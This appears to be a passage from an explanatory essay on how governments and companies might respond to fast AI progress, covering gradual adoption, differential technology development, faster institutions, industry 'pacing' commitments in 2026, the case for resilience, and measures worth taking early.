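Another way to gain time is to adopt a technology gradually. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be dangerous. If it does, some of the industries that have adopted it can't go back to the old technology. The longer the technology goes without a disaster, the more confident society can be that it is safe.

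Suppose, for illustration, that a technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous one has about an 18 percent chance of causing a disaster each year. After five years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8 percent, and after ten years to about 3 percent. The best policy in the model is therefore to start slowly and speed up later.

In the model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Adopting a year earlier adds one year of benefits, but an industry that can't go back suffers damage that keeps growing as long as the technology improves. Faster improvement raises that long-term loss more than it raises the first year's benefit.

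In this model, companies adopt a technology too quickly when they don't pay for the damage it causes. A tax on using the technology helps, but a single rate for all industries generally isn't enough, because some are much riskier than others. A government might therefore allow AI in advertising long before it allows AI to control a power grid.

These results depend on strong assumptions. In the basic model, people learn simply because time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. If they learn mainly from use, as with most software faults, delaying adoption also delays the evidence. Small trials could help, though they might miss harms that appear only at scale. The model also assumes one society making one decision, so it leaves out foreign rivals that could gain by adopting sooner. And it covers only adoption, so the delay it recommends would do little about harm that a company's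 unreleased AI could cause.

### Developing the protection first

Governments can also try to change the order in which technologies arrive. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) propose delaying technologies that increase risks and speeding up those that reduce them, including safety features, defences against misuse, and safer substitutes. Governments already do this when they subsidise solar power as a substitute for coal.

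The approach doesn't require anyone to stop progress as a whole, and it can still help after a harmful technology has begun to spread. A vaccine that can be adapted quickly to new viruses would be valuable even if nobody ever made a dangerous virus on purpose.

It does require someone to tell dangerous technologies from defensive ones. This is harder because new technologies depend on old ones, so a defence may need the dangerous technology as a component. Vaccine designers, for example, use many of the same tools as someone who wants to alter a virus.

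Faster research can also lengthen the time between a dangerous technology and the defence against it. Suppose the dangerous technology needs only six years of thinking, while the defence needs five years of thinking and then three years of trials. The world is exposed for two years. If AI makes the thinking four times as fast, the dangerous technology arrives after a year and a half and the defence after four years and three months, so the world is exposed for two years and nine months. This is a reason to begin the slow parts of a defence early, such as building factories or preparing clinical trials, even if AI will later design it.

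### Faster institutions

If progress speeds up, governments could try to make decisions faster too. Some delays, such as a fixed notice period in an emergency, have little value, and AI can help shorten others. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that civil servants in the United States and Britain who work on sensitive matters can't easily use the most powerful publicly available models. They recommend changing procurement rules and arranging secure access now, because officials need time to learn when to trust the models' advice.

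Suppose that two of the five years a rule takes are spent on analysis and drafting, and three on negotiation, consultation and preparing to comply. If AI makes analysis and drafting ten times as fast, the rule takes 3.2 years, which is still too slow for a gap of two and a half years.

Some of the remaining time makes a rule legitimate, because people affected by it need a chance to object and legislators have to persuade one another. AI could summarise thousands of objections, but lobbyists could also use it to write thousands more. Collingridge wanted decisions to involve people whom governments and large firms usually leave out, and a faster procedure could easily leave out more of them.

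### Slowing AI down on purpose

The responses so far take the pace of progress as given, although some change who adopts a technology and when. Governments or companies could instead slow AI development. In the arithmetic above, slowing from four times the old pace to twice the old pace lengthens the gap from two and a half years to five, which is just enough time to write the rule. Slowing down is useful only if somebody writes the rule in the meantime. It also delays any benefits of the technology, including new medicines, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful rival.

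In 2026, people inside the AI industry took up this idea too. An open letter that year, "Pacing the Frontier", and Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, both called it "pacing". Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", as the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat.

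Companies agreed to let in outside evaluators first because doing so is much easier for them than slowing down. Outside evaluation doesn't change the pace of progress, but it could make a later agreement to slow down possible, because no company will hold back for long if it can't check that its rivals are doing the same. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR could measure the company's acceleration but couldn't publish most of its best evidence.

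President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. On September 29 he and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

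On September 25 the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but it is far from an agreement on the pace of AI development, which would also require each country to verify what the other's data centres are doing.

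These measures leave each company to decide its own speed. As of December 2026, they mainly offer better information and a way to communicate.

### The case for waiting

Narayanan and Kapoor think that such drastic measures are unnecessary and could do harm. If hospitals, banks and factories take decades to reorganise around AI, regulators will see many small failures before the technology is entrenched. The evidence that firms use AI widely but not deeply supports this view so far. Medical regulators, aviation authorities and courts already control what people may do with a new tool, even without a law about AI.

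They recommend resilience, which means making society better at absorbing many kinds of shocks. A hospital with tested backups can recover from a cyberattack whether a person or an AI agent carried it out. Unlike a rule that depends on predicting a particular technology, a backup is still useful if the forecast was wrong. Restricting AI to a few trusted companies could reduce resilience, because everyone would then depend on the same few systems.

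This argument is strong for harms that grow with adoption. It is weaker for harms that need only one user or that begin inside an AI company, because slow adoption by hospitals doesn't delay those. Resilience also takes time to build, so a country that waits for the first attack before it orders backups, trains staff and tests its procedures has the same timing problem as one that waits to write a rule.

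### Decisions worth taking early either way

People who disagree about the pace of progress can still agree on measures that are cheap compared with the loss they might prevent. Suppose that being unprepared for very fast progress would cost 100 units. Preparation would cost 1 and a broad slowdown 30, and either would avoid the whole loss. Someone who sees a 5 percent chance of very fast progress expects to lose 5, so preparing is worthwhile but slowing down isn't. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance would find either worthwhile. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

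Gathering evidence sooner is the clearest example of a step that helps whether progress is slow or fast. Governments can require companies to report serious incidents and to give outside evaluators access to unreleased models, and they can ask businesses the same survey questions every year. This improves ordinary regulation if progress is slow, and gives governments more time to act on the evidence if progress is fast.

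Building the ability to act is nearly as easy to justify. Agencies can hire technical staff before they need them, arrange for officials to use AI securely and draft emergency rules that expire unless parliament renews them. Defences with everyday uses, such as disease monitoring and more secure software, are worth their cost even if no catastrophe happens.

Lawmakers can also decide who is responsible when an AI agent causes damage. MacAskill and Moorhouse list this among the questions that would become urgent with many independent agents, and firms already need an answer before they can let agents work unsupervised. A clear rule could therefore make adoption both faster and safer, and courts could refine the rule as cases arise.

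Agreements that nobody will want to sign later should also be made early, such as limits on using AI to seize power within a country. These limits would do little harm if AI never becomes powerful enough to enable such a seizure.

Detailed rules for products that don't exist yet are a poor choice on either view, since whoever writes them would be guessing at the harm and the remedy. The two views disagree about restrictive or permissive steps that have significant downsides and are hard to undo, such as limiting the size of training runs or publishing the weights of the most capable models. Someone who expects slow diffusion will see little reason to limit training runs and may see openness as a source of resilience. Someone who expects that a single user will be able to cause a catastrophe will want to delay publishing the weights until defences are in place, because nobody can take them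 back.
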